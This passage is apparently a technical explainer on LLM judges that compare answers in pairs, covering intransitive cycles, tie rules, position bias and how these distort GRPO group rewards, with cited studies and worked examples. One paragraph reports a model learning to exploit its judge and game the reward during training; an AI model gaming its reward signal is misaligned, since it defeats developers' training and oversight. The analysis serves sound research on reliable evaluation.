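| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 0.112 | 21.37% | 1.12% | 0.265 |
| Best one ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 0.134 | 22.48% | 0.25% | 0.259 |
| Top two close, third behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 0.122 | 22.86% | 1.86% | 0.263 |
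| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 0.143 | 20.87% | 1.99% | 0.263 |

With ties, GPT-4-Turbo's rate was roughly twice as high when the models being compared were close in quality as when they were far apart. GPT-3.5-Turbo's stayed between 21% and 23% throughout. Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not tell good answers from bad ones, so the gap in quality made no difference.

### What ties do to the rate

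Dropping the tie rule cuts GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate for the close models from 20.87% to 1.99%, which is lower than GPT-4-Turbo's 2.86%. So the choice of rule can determine which judge looks more consistent.

When a judge compares three responses in pairs and picks a winner each time, the three verdicts can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles. If the judge can also declare ties, there are 27 possible outcomes. Thirteen of them are rankings, some with shared places, and the other 14 break transitivity. Twelve of those 14 include at least one tie.

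A tie rule can create violations even when the judge's preferences are consistent. Suppose the probabilities are 0.52 for A over B, 0.52 for B over C and 0.54 for A over C. These fit the hidden-score formula almost exactly. But the rule that Xu and colleagues used treats the first two comparisons as ties and the third as a win for A, which counts as a violation.

Something similar probably inflated GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate. Its verdicts depended mostly on position, so averaging over both orders left many probabilities near 0.5, some just inside the tie range and some just outside. Without the tie rule, the winners were determined by small remaining preferences. Xu and colleagues suggest that these came from other fixed biases, such as one towards longer answers. Such a bias can produce a consistent ranking that has little to do with quality.

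Researchers also differ in how many answers they put in a set. *TrustJudge* (2025) allows ties and defines its rate as the share of sets of $k$ answers that contain at least one violation. Larger sets are more likely to contain one. If a judge picks each winner by coin toss and never calls a tie, 25% of triples contain a cycle, compared with 62.5% of sets of four and 88% of sets of five. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the set size and how ties were treated.

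### How position bias creates cycles, and hides them

To find out how much position bias contributed, Xu and colleagues looked separately at the instructions on which all three comparisons had the same winner in both orders. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three close models, 217 of the 805 instructions met this condition. Only one of the 217 had a non-transitive triple, compared with 67 of the other 588, or about 11%. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, more than 96% of instructions had at least one comparison whose result depended on order.

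They conclude that position bias is a major cause but not the only one, because some violations remain where order has no effect. They attribute these to the judge's own criteria, which may shift from pair to pair as in rock-paper-scissors, but one case in 217 is weak evidence for that. The comparison also can't show that position bias caused all of the other 67 violations. When answers are close in quality, the judge is more likely both to flip its verdict when their order is swapped and to produce cycles, so the two would be correlated to some extent even if position bias didn't cause the cycles.

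Position bias doesn't always raise the rate, though. If a judge always picks the answer it reads first, its verdicts don't depend on what the answers say, and its cycle rate depends only on how the developer orders them. As noted in the first section, the rate is zero if the developer always shows the lower-numbered rollout first. If the developer picks the order at random for each pair, each verdict is a coin toss. Three tosses have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are cycles (1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, or the reverse), so the rate is 25%. If the developer judges each pair in both orders and averages the verdicts, every pair ties and the rate is zero.

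The same reasoning works for weaker biases. Suppose three answers are equally good, the judge picks the first one it reads with probability $q$, and its verdicts are independent. When pairs appear in list order, the chance of a cycle is

$$q^2(1-q) + q(1-q)^2 = q(1-q)$$

Suppose a judge ignores the content of three answers and compares them in pairs, each time picking the answer shown first with probability $q$, independently of its other choices. If the three answers keep the same order in every pair, the judge's preferences are cyclic with probability $q(1-q)$. This is 25% for a judge with no position bias ($q = 0.5$), 9% for one that picks the first answer 90% of the time, and zero for one that always does. If the order is chosen at random for each pair, the probability is 25% whatever the value of $q$.

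The BayesJudge estimates from the previous section show how misleading this can be. For equally good summaries in list order, the estimated cycle rates are about 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 18% for GPT-4o-mini and 25% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Haiku 4.5 would look the most consistent, even though it has by far the strongest position bias of the three.

With real judges, using a single random order raised the rate of non-transitive triples for the stronger judge, GPT-4-Turbo. It produced 17% to 44% fewer of them when judging in both orders, with the smallest reduction for the three close models. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, judging in both orders slightly increased the rate, presumably because it created ties.

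### Why a transitive judge can still be wrong

Many wrong verdicts don't create a cycle. If the true ranking is A, B, C and the judge gets only A against B wrong, its verdicts form the ranking B, A, C. A single error creates a cycle only when the judge prefers C to A, and A against C is usually the easiest of the three comparisons. Counting cycles therefore misses single errors between neighbours, which are the most likely ones.

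Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give a more extreme example. A method that shuffles the candidates at random and answers every comparison according to that shuffle never produces a cycle, yet its ranking changes completely from one run to the next. They also point out that counting cycles can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

They found a milder version of this split in practice. Three small open-weight judges compared people waiting for housing support or emergency care, with each pair shown in random order. A Llama judge had the fewest cycles on all four datasets but never had the most stable ranking across runs. A Qwen judge had the most stable rankings on all four, but also the most cycles on three. Each run compared a different random sample of pairs, so some of the instability came from the sampling.

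### A low average that touches many prompts

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, counted cycles separately for each document. They used 30 articles, each with summaries from the same eight systems. Four judges compared every pair of summaries three times on each of four criteria, naming a winner without explanation. The results for coherence were:

| Judge | Mean share of cyclic triples | Articles with at least one cycle | Highest share for one article |
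|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 30.4% |

The other criteria gave mean rates in the same range, and the share of articles with a cycle reached 66.7% for Llama on fluency.

Gupta and Kumar argue that low average rates of cyclic triples hide widespread inconsistency. Part of the contrast arises because each article has 56 triples, any of which could be cyclic. At Llama's rate of 0.8%, about 36% of articles would contain a cycle if cycles occurred independently across triples, and 33.3% did. At Mistral's rate, about 90% would contain one, but only half did, so its cycles were concentrated in fewer articles than independence would predict. In the worst article, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, more than a judge tossing a coin would average.

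We should expect some bunching because one verdict can cause several cycles. If the judge ranks eight answers perfectly except that it prefers the worst to the best, each of the six answers in between forms a cycle with those two.

A developer who has compared every pair can count the cycles without listing them. In a triple with no cycle, exactly one answer beats the other two. An answer with $s_i$ wins does this in $\binom{s_i}{2}$ triples, and all remaining triples are cyclic. The number of cycles in a group of $G$ answers is therefore

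$$T = \binom{G}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{G} \binom{s_i}{2}$$

Pokharel and colleagues trace this formula to work by Kendall and Smith on human judges. Win counts get closer together as the number of cycles rises. For eight rollouts with 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, the sum is 56 and there are no cycles. If four rollouts have four wins each and the other four have three each, the sum is 36 and there are 20 cycles.

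Gupta and Kumar's low rates are hard to interpret because they don't state which summary came first in each comparison. They report 40,320 pairwise calls, which is exactly 30 articles × 28 pairs × 3 repeats × 4 judges × 4 criteria, so there were no calls left to test the pairs in the reverse order. If the same system always came first, position bias could have hidden cycles, as it does for the judge that always picks the first answer.

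They also tested whether combining the verdicts differently would bring the rankings closer to human ones. They compared win rate with Bradley–Terry scores, the Schulze voting method and two methods for finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs ranked in the same order as by humans minus the share ranked in the opposite order.

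For Llama, win rate scored 0.571, while Schulze and the exact version of the fewest-contradictions method scored 0.643. For GPT-4o-mini, win rate scored 0.714 and the other two scored 0.643. All five methods scored 0.643 for Qwen and 0.071 for Mistral. With only 28 pairs, a gap of 0.071 means a single pair changed places. Gupta and Kumar conclude that repairing cycles doesn't help when there are so few, but the test is too coarse to detect a small benefit or harm. The test also appears to rank the eight systems once over all the articles. Training needs a ranking for each prompt, and one cycle matters more there.

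Newer judges don't necessarily have fewer cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

### Reasoning can raise accuracy and intransitivity together

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that having a judge explain its reasoning first does not always affect its accuracy and consistency in the same way. They ran GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench with and without brief reasoning, showing each pair of responses in both orders. They combined the results from the two orders either by taking a verdict from each and calling a tie if the verdicts disagreed, or by averaging the probabilities behind the verdicts.

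| Judge and method | Intransitive triples, with reasoning | Without reasoning | Accuracy, with reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdicts | 2.6% | 2.2% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o, probabilities | 0.7% | 0.3% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, verdicts | 23.4% | 21.8% | 76.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, probabilities | 4.0% | 2.3% | 80.0% | 76.5% |

In all four rows, reasoning raised both accuracy and intransitivity. The differences for GPT-4o are small, and on RewardBench its accuracy fell from 90.5% without reasoning to 88.6% with it when averaging probabilities. Combining verdicts gave intransitivity rates several times higher than averaging probabilities did, again because it turns every flip into a tie.

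Wang and colleagues also measured how far the judge's preference shifted, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the two answers swapped places. For GPT-4o on MT-Bench, the average shift was smaller with reasoning (0.108) than without it (0.132), but the average squared shift, which gives more weight to large changes, was larger (0.100 against 0.056). With reasoning, the two averages are nearly equal, which is possible only if almost every shift is close to 0 or 1. So the judge's preference hardly changed for most pairs and reversed almost completely for roughly one in ten, whereas without reasoning it shifted for more pairs, but by less.

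These extreme reversals may explain some of the extra intransitivity. If a judge gives A a probability near 1 in one order and near 0 in the other, the average is close to 0.5, and a tiny difference from 0.5 decides the winner. Less extreme probabilities would preserve more information about which answer the judge favoured overall.

The older experiments by Xu and colleagues gave similar results. When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned before comparing the three close models, the number of instructions with the same winners in both orders rose from 217 to 301. The number with a non-transitive triple also rose, from 68 to 153, or from 23 to 47 without the tie rule. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria instead made little difference, with 64 violations.

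By contrast, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that deep reasoning can make judges more consistent. The two results need not conflict, because this test covers both transitivity and how stable verdicts on single pairs are, and reasoning also made GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on single pairs more stable. Even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best judges in the test, failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

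### From different models to rollouts of one model

Most of this evidence comes from evaluation. Xu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared answers from different models, and Gupta and Kumar compared summaries from different systems. The items in Pokharel and colleagues' study weren't answers. The paper on HIPPO, a training method covered in the section on anchors, reports rates for rollouts of a single model.

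The arithmetic of ties, order and win counts applies to any group, but measured cycle rates are harder to generalise because they depend on how close the answers are in quality. Pokharel and colleagues show this with a simulated judge whose items are evenly spaced in quality. The judge confuses only near neighbours, so the number of cycles grows in proportion to the number of items, while the number of triples grows with the cube of that number. Adding better and worse items therefore lowers the share of triples that are cyclic, even though the judge is no better at telling neighbours apart.

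Rollouts of one model probably produce cycles more often than answers from different systems, because they are closer in quality. However, they also tend to share a style and a typical length, which may leave a judge fewer competing strengths to switch between. That would reduce cycles caused by shifting criteria, but not those caused by answer order or chance.

At GPT-4-Turbo's rate of 2.86% for close models, a group of eight rollouts would have between one and two cycles among its 56 triples. If the rollouts were so alike that the judge was guessing, and each pair appeared in a random order, there would be 14 cycles on average.

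## What do these faults do to the rewards of a group of rollouts?

The effect of wrong verdicts on the model being trained depends on how they change the win counts in a group of rollouts. A group of four is enough to show this.

Rollouts A, B, C and D have quality 4, 3, 2 and 1. The judge picks the rollout it reads first unless the second is better by at least 2, so it makes mistakes only when the two differ by 1. Repeating a comparison in the same order always gives the same verdict. The developer lists the rollouts and has the judge compare every pair once, reading the one listed earlier first.

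Suppose the list runs D, C, B, A. The judge prefers D to C, C to B and B to A, because the answer listed second is better by only 1 in each pair. It gets the other three pairs right, so A beats C and D, and B beats D. A and B win two comparisons each, and C and D win one each. Two of the four triples are cyclic: A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, while B beats D, D beats C and C beats B. The qualities put the answers in a strict order, so position bias alone created these cycles.

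The win rates are 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/6. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the list runs A, B, C, D instead, the same judge makes no mistakes and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The table adds two other list orders and gives the correlation between each set of advantages and the correct set.

| List order | Wins for A, B, C, D | Cyclic triples | Advantages for A, B, C, D | Correlation with correct advantages |
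|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.00 |
| D, C, B, A | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0.89 |
| A, C, B, D | 3, 1, 2, 0 | 0 | +1.34, −0.45, +0.45, −1.34 | 0.80 |
| B, A, D, C | 2, 3, 0, 1 | 0 | +0.45, +1.34, −1.34, −0.45 | 0.60 |

Of the three faulty orders, the one with cycles gives advantages closest to the correct ones. Its three wrong verdicts contradict one another and partly cancel in the win counts. With the order A, C, B, D, a single wrong verdict makes training lower the probability of B, the second-best rollout, and raise that of C. With B, A, D, C, training pushes B's probability up three times as hard as A's.

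According to *GRRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for machine translation, any ranking inversion within a group gives GRPO gradients that mislead training. The example supports this, but it also shows that some inversions do more harm than others. Swapping A and B leaves both advantages positive, whereas swapping B and C reverses the direction of both updates.

Only one of the 24 possible list orders gives the correct advantages. The next two sections use these rollouts to show what judging in both orders and comparing with an anchor would change.

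### Errors that cancel on average

The developer could instead choose the order at random for each pair. Each of the three comparisons between neighbours is then equally likely to go either way, so there are eight equally likely combinations of results. Averaged over all eight, the advantages are +1.03, +0.52, −0.52 and −1.03, which rank the rollouts correctly. But a training step uses just one of the eight combinations. Only one of them gives the correct win counts, and three contain at least one cycle.

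In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a computer task. Showing the judge a different selection of screenshots changed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point but flipped 5% to 7% of its individual verdicts. Rerunning it on the same input at a temperature of 0.7 flipped 6% to 9%. They point out that such flips average out in evaluation but not in reward labelling, where training uses each label on its own. Their judges scored one run at a time, so these figures don't measure order effects, but the argument applies to any verdict that becomes a reward.

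Training adds up the updates from many groups, so errors unrelated to the answers' content tend to cancel over a long run, though they make learning slower and less reliable. The model can learn to exploit errors that depend on the content, which don't cancel.

Whether position bias favours a type of answer depends on how the system orders the rollouts. If the order is random, the bias favours no type. But if the system lists rollouts in the order they finish, the short ones will usually come first, and a judge that favours the second position will reward length.

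### A general model of position bias

The judge in the example follows a strict threshold. A more realistic judge makes mistakes with some probability, which falls as the quality gap grows. Suppose that rollout $i$, shown first, beats rollout $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j \mid i \text{ first}) = \sigma(s_i - s_j + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $s_i$ is the quality of rollout $i$ and $b$ is the judge's position bias. A positive $b$ favours the first answer and a negative one the second. This is the *BayesJudge* model with different symbols, and $b$ is twice that model's bias estimate. It comes to about −0.22 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.14 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

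Take a fixed list order first. The rollout in place $k$ of the list appears first in $G-k$ comparisons and second in $k-1$. If all rollouts are equally good, it wins each comparison of the first kind with probability $q = \sigma(b)$ and each of the second kind with probability $1-q$. Small differences in quality change these probabilities by roughly $q(1-q)$ times the gap, because that is the slope of $\sigma$ at $b$. Adding up all the comparisons gives an expected win rate of

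$$\mathbb{E}[w_i] \approx \frac{1}{2} + q(1-q)\frac{G}{G-1}(s_i - \bar{s}) + \left(q - \frac{1}{2}\right)\frac{G+1-2k_i}{G-1}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the mean quality of the group and $k_i$ is the place of rollout $i$ in the list.

The last term is the reward a rollout gets for its place in the list. For GPT-4o-mini, $q$ is about 0.24, so among eight equally good rollouts, the one at the top has an expected win rate of about 0.24 and the one at the bottom about 0.76, with the others evenly spaced in between. A developer can check for this without extra judge calls by averaging the win rate for each place over many groups. If the system lists rollouts in random order, any trend from top to bottom is position bias.

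Position bias also weakens the effect of a rollout's quality on its expected win rate. The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 for an unbiased judge, 0.18 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.009 for Haiku 4.5. A small improvement in a rollout therefore raises its expected win rate about 1/28 as much with Haiku 4.5 as with an unbiased judge.

Choosing the order at random for each pair removes the reward for place but leaves the weaker response to quality. It also turns the bias into extra randomness. If rollout $i$ beats $j$ with probability $p_1$ when shown first and $p_2$ when shown second, its overall chance is $\bar{p} = (p_1+p_2)/2$. The variance of the verdict is

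$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{2} + \frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{4}$$

The last term is the variance from the random order. It equals $(F-R)/4$, where $F-R$ is the part of the flip rate due to order. So if order accounts for 20 percentage points of a judge's flip rate, shuffling adds 0.05 to the variance of each verdict, and the total variance of a verdict is at most 0.25.

Suppose an unbiased judge would pick the better of two answers 88% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini's bias, the better answer wins 70% of the time when it comes first and 96% when it comes second. If the order is random, it wins 83% of the time, and the variance of the verdict is 0.141, compared with 0.105 for the unbiased judge.

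The effect on a group depends on how much of the spread in win rates comes from quality and how much from position in the list and chance. The table gives rough values for eight rollouts of similar quality. Their qualities have a standard deviation of 0.5, so an unbiased judge would prefer the better of two rollouts one standard deviation apart 62% of the time. The calculation assumes that verdicts are independent and that position in the list is unrelated to quality.

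| Judge's position bias | Share of spread due to quality, random order | Share due to quality, fixed list order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (−0.22) | 36% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini (−1.14) | 24% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (−4.7) | under 1% | under 1% |

Random order does better than a fixed list because some of the bias in each rollout's verdicts cancels out. In a fixed list, the rollout at the top is always shown first, so the bias pushes all seven of its verdicts the same way. But even with an unbiased judge, most of the spread in rewards comes from chance when the rollouts are this similar. The bias estimates come from comparisons of summaries, so these figures illustrate the size of the effect but don't predict it for other tasks.

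### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages don't show how much of a group's spread is noise. If the qualities in the previous example had a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 0.5, about 13% of the spread in an unbiased judge's verdicts would come from quality. At 0.1 the share would be about 2%, but the advantages would be just as large.

When rewards are win rates, dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies noise by a limited amount. If a judge picks winners by coin toss, the win rates of eight rollouts typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a perfect ranking. Without the division, that judge's updates would still be a little over half as large as a perfect judge's.

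In the previous section's group of eight with 20 cycles, each rollout in the upper half wins one more of its seven comparisons than each rollout in the lower half. GRPO still gives the upper half an advantage of +1 and the lower half −1.

A penalty or bonus can cause a similar problem. *EFRame* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, describes rewards that combine correctness with smaller terms for qualities such as length or format. If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, only the smaller terms differ, and the division scales up those differences. Training can then reward a wrong answer for being short. *EFRame* therefore uses binary rewards wherever possible.

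When every rollout in a group gets the same pairwise reward, a small length penalty can determine the entire update. Suppose rollout A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each wins one of its two comparisons, and the developer subtracts length penalties of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Normalizing the rewards within the group then gives advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

### When can one score per rollout reproduce the verdicts?

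GRPO gives each rollout a single number, and some sets of verdicts don't fit any such numbers. Write $m_{ij}$ for the margin by which the judge prefers rollout $i$ to $j$, with $m_{ji} = -m_{ij}$. The margin might be plus or minus one, a graded strength or the log-odds of the verdict. Scores reproduce the margins exactly if $m_{ij} = s_i - s_j$ for every pair. When the judge has compared every pair, such scores exist if and only if

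$$m_{ij} + m_{jk} + m_{ki} = 0$$

for every triple. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) develops this condition as a test of consistency.

Differences between scores add up along a chain, as the *Think-RM* formula assumes, so they always meet the condition. Conversely, if every sum is zero, the developer can assign scores by giving one rollout a zero and each of the others its margin over that rollout. The condition guarantees that these scores reproduce every other margin. If the developer skips some pairs, checking triples is no longer enough, because the margins around a longer loop can still contradict each other.

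Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with a cycle of three answers, each preferred to the next with probability 2/3. Each preference has log-odds of ln 2, or about 0.69. These sum to 2.08 around the cycle, so no scores can reproduce all three preferences. They also prove that the smallest possible error of a scalar reward grows at least with the square of such sums.

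The condition is stricter than the absence of cycles. When a judge reports only which answer is better, and each verdict counts as plus or minus one, the verdicts around a correctly ordered triple sum to plus or minus one, and those around a cyclic triple sum to plus or minus three. Neither sum is zero, so even a perfect judge's verdicts fail the condition. Scores can reproduce the order of a perfect ranking but not its margins, because the verdicts make all three gaps equal, while the score gap between first and third must be the sum of the two gaps between neighbours.

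Position bias also breaks the condition. In the logistic model with a fixed list order, the log-odds margin is $s_i - s_j + b$ for any rollout $i$ listed before $j$. Summing the margins around a triple in list order adds $b$ twice and subtracts it once, so the sum is $b$ for every triple, whatever the rollouts' qualities.

### What averaging keeps and what it discards

When no scores fit exactly, a developer can look for the ones that fit best. The least-squares scores minimise the sum of $(m_{ij} - (s_i - s_j))^2$ over all pairs. Setting the derivative with respect to $s_i$ to zero, and requiring the scores to add up to zero, gives

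$$s_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j m_{ij}$$

Each rollout's least-squares score is its average margin, which *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* identifies as the Borda count, a long-established voting rule. If every verdict counts as plus or minus one, a rollout's average margin depends only on its number of wins. Win-rate rewards and least-squares scores therefore give the same advantages, so a developer who counts wins is already using the best scalar fit in the least-squares sense.

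The calculation splits the verdicts into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic remainder, which doesn't affect the reward because each rollout's margins in it add up to zero. A pure three-way cycle consists only of this remainder. Each rollout has one win and one loss, so all three scores are equal and, without a penalty or bonus, the model learns nothing from the group. A group of eight can't tie in this way when every comparison has a winner, because each rollout would need 3.5 wins.

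When the four rollouts are listed in the order D, C, B, A, their least-squares scores are 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. These scores account for only 17% of the sum of squared margins, compared with 83% for the correct ranking. A large unexplained share is therefore a sign that the scores are unreliable. A small share is weaker evidence that they are reliable, because the wrong ranking produced by the order B, A, D, C also accounts for 83%.

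GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this warning, because it turns scores of 0.25 into advantages of 1. The *Think-RM* formula from the first section divides by the strength of the verdicts instead, which would give these four rollouts advantages of +0.35, +0.35, −0.35 and −0.35. A contradictory group would then have less influence on training than a consistent one.

Averaging removes only part of a position bias. With a fixed list order, the least-squares score of the rollout in place $k$ contains an extra $b(G+1-2k)/G$. For a group of eight, these extra terms account for 75% of the bias, measured by sums of squares, and they look like differences in quality. The other 25% goes into the cyclic remainder.

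Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion about human raters. The paper models a comparison with three parts: the difference in quality, a multiplier for the rater's attention to it, and an added term for effects such as answer order. If the added term behaves like a difference between scores, a reward model fits it perfectly, as if it were quality. If all three parts can vary freely from pair to pair, any set of quality scores can explain the same data, and more comparisons don't help.

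Xing also shows that averaging can reverse a ranking even when the rater prefers the better answer in every pair. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C the worst. The rater prefers A to B and A to C with probability 0.60 each, but B to C with probability 0.88, perhaps because C's faults are more obvious beside B. On average, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, so B gets the higher reward. Taking the majority verdict for each pair would give A two wins, B one and C none. Keeping the judge's confidence is therefore not always better than taking the majority verdict, because confidence may reflect how easy a difference is to see rather than how large it is.

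The part of real human preferences that scores can't express may be small. Xing tested votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. After removing ties and pairs of models with few votes, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average. Chance would rarely produce a part this large (p = 0.008), but the evidence weakened when he counted ties as half-wins. The votes also combine many prompts and people, and combining them can create cycles or hide cycles on a single prompt.

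### Can cycles make training go in circles?

A cycle within one group mostly removes information. Over repeated updates, it could also keep changing which answer training favours. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the model mostly writes A, C has the highest win rate, so training raises the probability of C. Once the model mostly writes C, training favours B, and later A again.

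Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, proved that this can happen in Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). This method raises the probability of answers that tend to win comparisons, while limiting how far the model moves from a reference model. For one prompt with a fixed set of possible answers, each round has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)}(i)\,\exp\left(\gamma \sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_t(j)\right)$$

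Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that answer $i$ beats answer $j$, $\mu_t$ is the distribution from which opponents are drawn, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the update. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how closely the reference follows the current model, and $\lambda$ is the share of opponents that come from the current model.

The oscillation result covers three answers that beat one another in a circle, each with probability $1/2 + a$. The fixed reference and the fixed source of opponents both give the three answers equal probability. Under these assumptions, equal probabilities are a possible resting point for training, but an unstable one if

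$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\gamma^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

A model that starts near, but not at, equal probabilities then oscillates around them and never settles. This is more likely with stronger preferences, larger updates, more opponents from the current model, and a reference that follows the current model more closely.

With preference probabilities of 2/3 and $\alpha = 0.9$, the instability begins when $\gamma\lambda$ exceeds about 4.5. A separate theorem that holds for any set of preferences guarantees convergence here when $\gamma\lambda$ is below about 0.7. If the reference follows the current model completely ($\alpha = 1$), any cycle makes the resting point unstable as long as some opponents come from the current model.

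Chen and colleagues also ran simulations with 118 cyclic sets of preferences among four answers. They built these sets from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. For each pair of answers, they chose a quality such as helpfulness at random and turned the difference in ratings into a preference probability. Oscillations grew on average as updates became stronger or the reference followed the model more closely, but they varied a lot between sets. The simulations updated a list of four probabilities and did not train a language model.

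GRPO with win-rate rewards has a similar feedback loop, because a rollout's expected reward is its chance of beating other answers from the current model. But the proof doesn't cover GRPO, which takes small steps based on sampled groups and chooses among an enormous number of possible answers. Chen and colleagues found similar behaviour in Direct Preference Optimization, another method that trains on preference pairs, so the problem isn't limited to IPO.

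Cycles in the judge's preferences can make the trained model oscillate only if the same answers keep beating one another in the same way from round to round. The logistic model of position bias doesn't produce such cycles when the order is random, because the better answer has more than an even chance of winning when averaged over both orders, however strong the bias. Cycles caused by position or chance therefore add noise, and only those that come from the judge's own criteria could sustain an oscillation. The evidence for cycles of that kind in GPT-4-Turbo was one instruction out of 217.

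### Evidence from training runs

A brief search found no published experiment that trains two models with the same judge and changes only how the developer handles answer order, though it may have missed one. The evidence for the harm described so far therefore comes from calculations and from measurements of judges.

Some developers take precautions without reporting how much those precautions help. In their work on Rubric-ARM, Xu and colleagues randomise the order of the answers when they collect rewards, and write that this further reduces position bias in training the final model. They base this on the judge's stable accuracy across different orders rather than on a comparison of trained models. By the calculation above, randomising would stop the judge from rewarding an answer's place in the list, but the rewards would still be noisier and respond less to quality.

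*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on judges of generated images, warns that a judge whose accuracy drops sharply when its inputs are swapped produces a spurious reward tied to their order. The paper tests for position bias by comparing judges' accuracy in the two orders.

When Reflection, an AI company, trained its Beam model with GRPO, the judge compared each rollout with a fixed answer to the same prompt. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the rollout and the fixed answer appeared in the same order for all rollouts of a prompt so that position bias would cancel within the group. The report's account of this training doesn't include a comparison run with a different order.

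Beam's development shows that a flawed judge can ruin a training run. Under the first training recipe, the model's score in Reflection's own chat evaluation peaked early and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit the judge. The second recipe used stronger judges and stronger fixed answers, but scores levelled off early. They rose throughout training only after Reflection also fixed several ways of gaming the reward. Reflection also tried using the judge's token preferences as rewards, but these gave nearly the maximum reward for tiny or non-existent differences in quality. None of these changes isolates the effect of answer order or cycles.

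There is also some evidence that training can tolerate these faults. The image generator in *Pref-GRPO* improved by almost six points even though the judge apparently compared each pair in only one order. But without a measurement of that judge's position bias, we can't tell how much the training overcame.

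## What does judging each pair in both orders fix?

Judging each pair in both orders stops a rollout from gaining or losing reward because of its place in the list. It doesn't restore a biased judge's sensitivity to small differences in quality or remove cycles that come from the judge's own criteria.

In the previous section's example with four rollouts, the judge picks the answer it reads first unless the second is better by at least 2. When it judges every pair in both orders, two neighbours win once each, so each gets half a win. The judge is right in both orders on the other three pairs. The rewards for A, B, C and D become 0.83, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.17, whatever order the developer lists them in.

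The ranking is now correct, but the gaps between rewards are not. Correct rewards would be equally spaced at 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, but the gap between B and C is twice as large as the gaps between A and B and between C and D. The advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Their correlation with the correct advantages is 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the three faulty list orders.

### Four ways to use the calls

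If the judge returns only A or B, averaging the two verdicts is the same as calling a disagreement a tie, because a win and a loss average to half a win. The two rules differ when the judge gives a probability. If it prefers A with probability 0.95 when A comes first and 0.30 when A comes second, averaging gives A 0.625 and the tie rule gives it 0.5. The rules also differ when the judge can declare ties. A win in one order and a tie in the other average to 0.75, but a strict tie rule records 0.5.

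A developer can also discard the pairs on which the verdicts disagree and compute each win rate from the rest. In the example, A and B then win all their remaining comparisons and C and D lose all of theirs, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. A and B get the same reward, even though A had two clear wins and B only one, because each response's wins are divided by its number of remaining comparisons.

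The cheapest option shows each pair once, in random order, as Xu and colleagues did with Rubric-ARM.

| Method | Calls for 8 rollouts | Rewards for A, B, C, D | Reward for place in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 28 | one of eight outcomes, averaging 0.83, 0.67, 0.33, 0.17 | removed on average |
| Both orders, averaged | 56 | 0.83, 0.67, 0.33, 0.17 | removed exactly |
| Both orders, disagreement is a tie | 56 | 0.83, 0.67, 0.33, 0.17 | removed exactly |
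| Both orders, disagreement discarded | 56 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | removed exactly |

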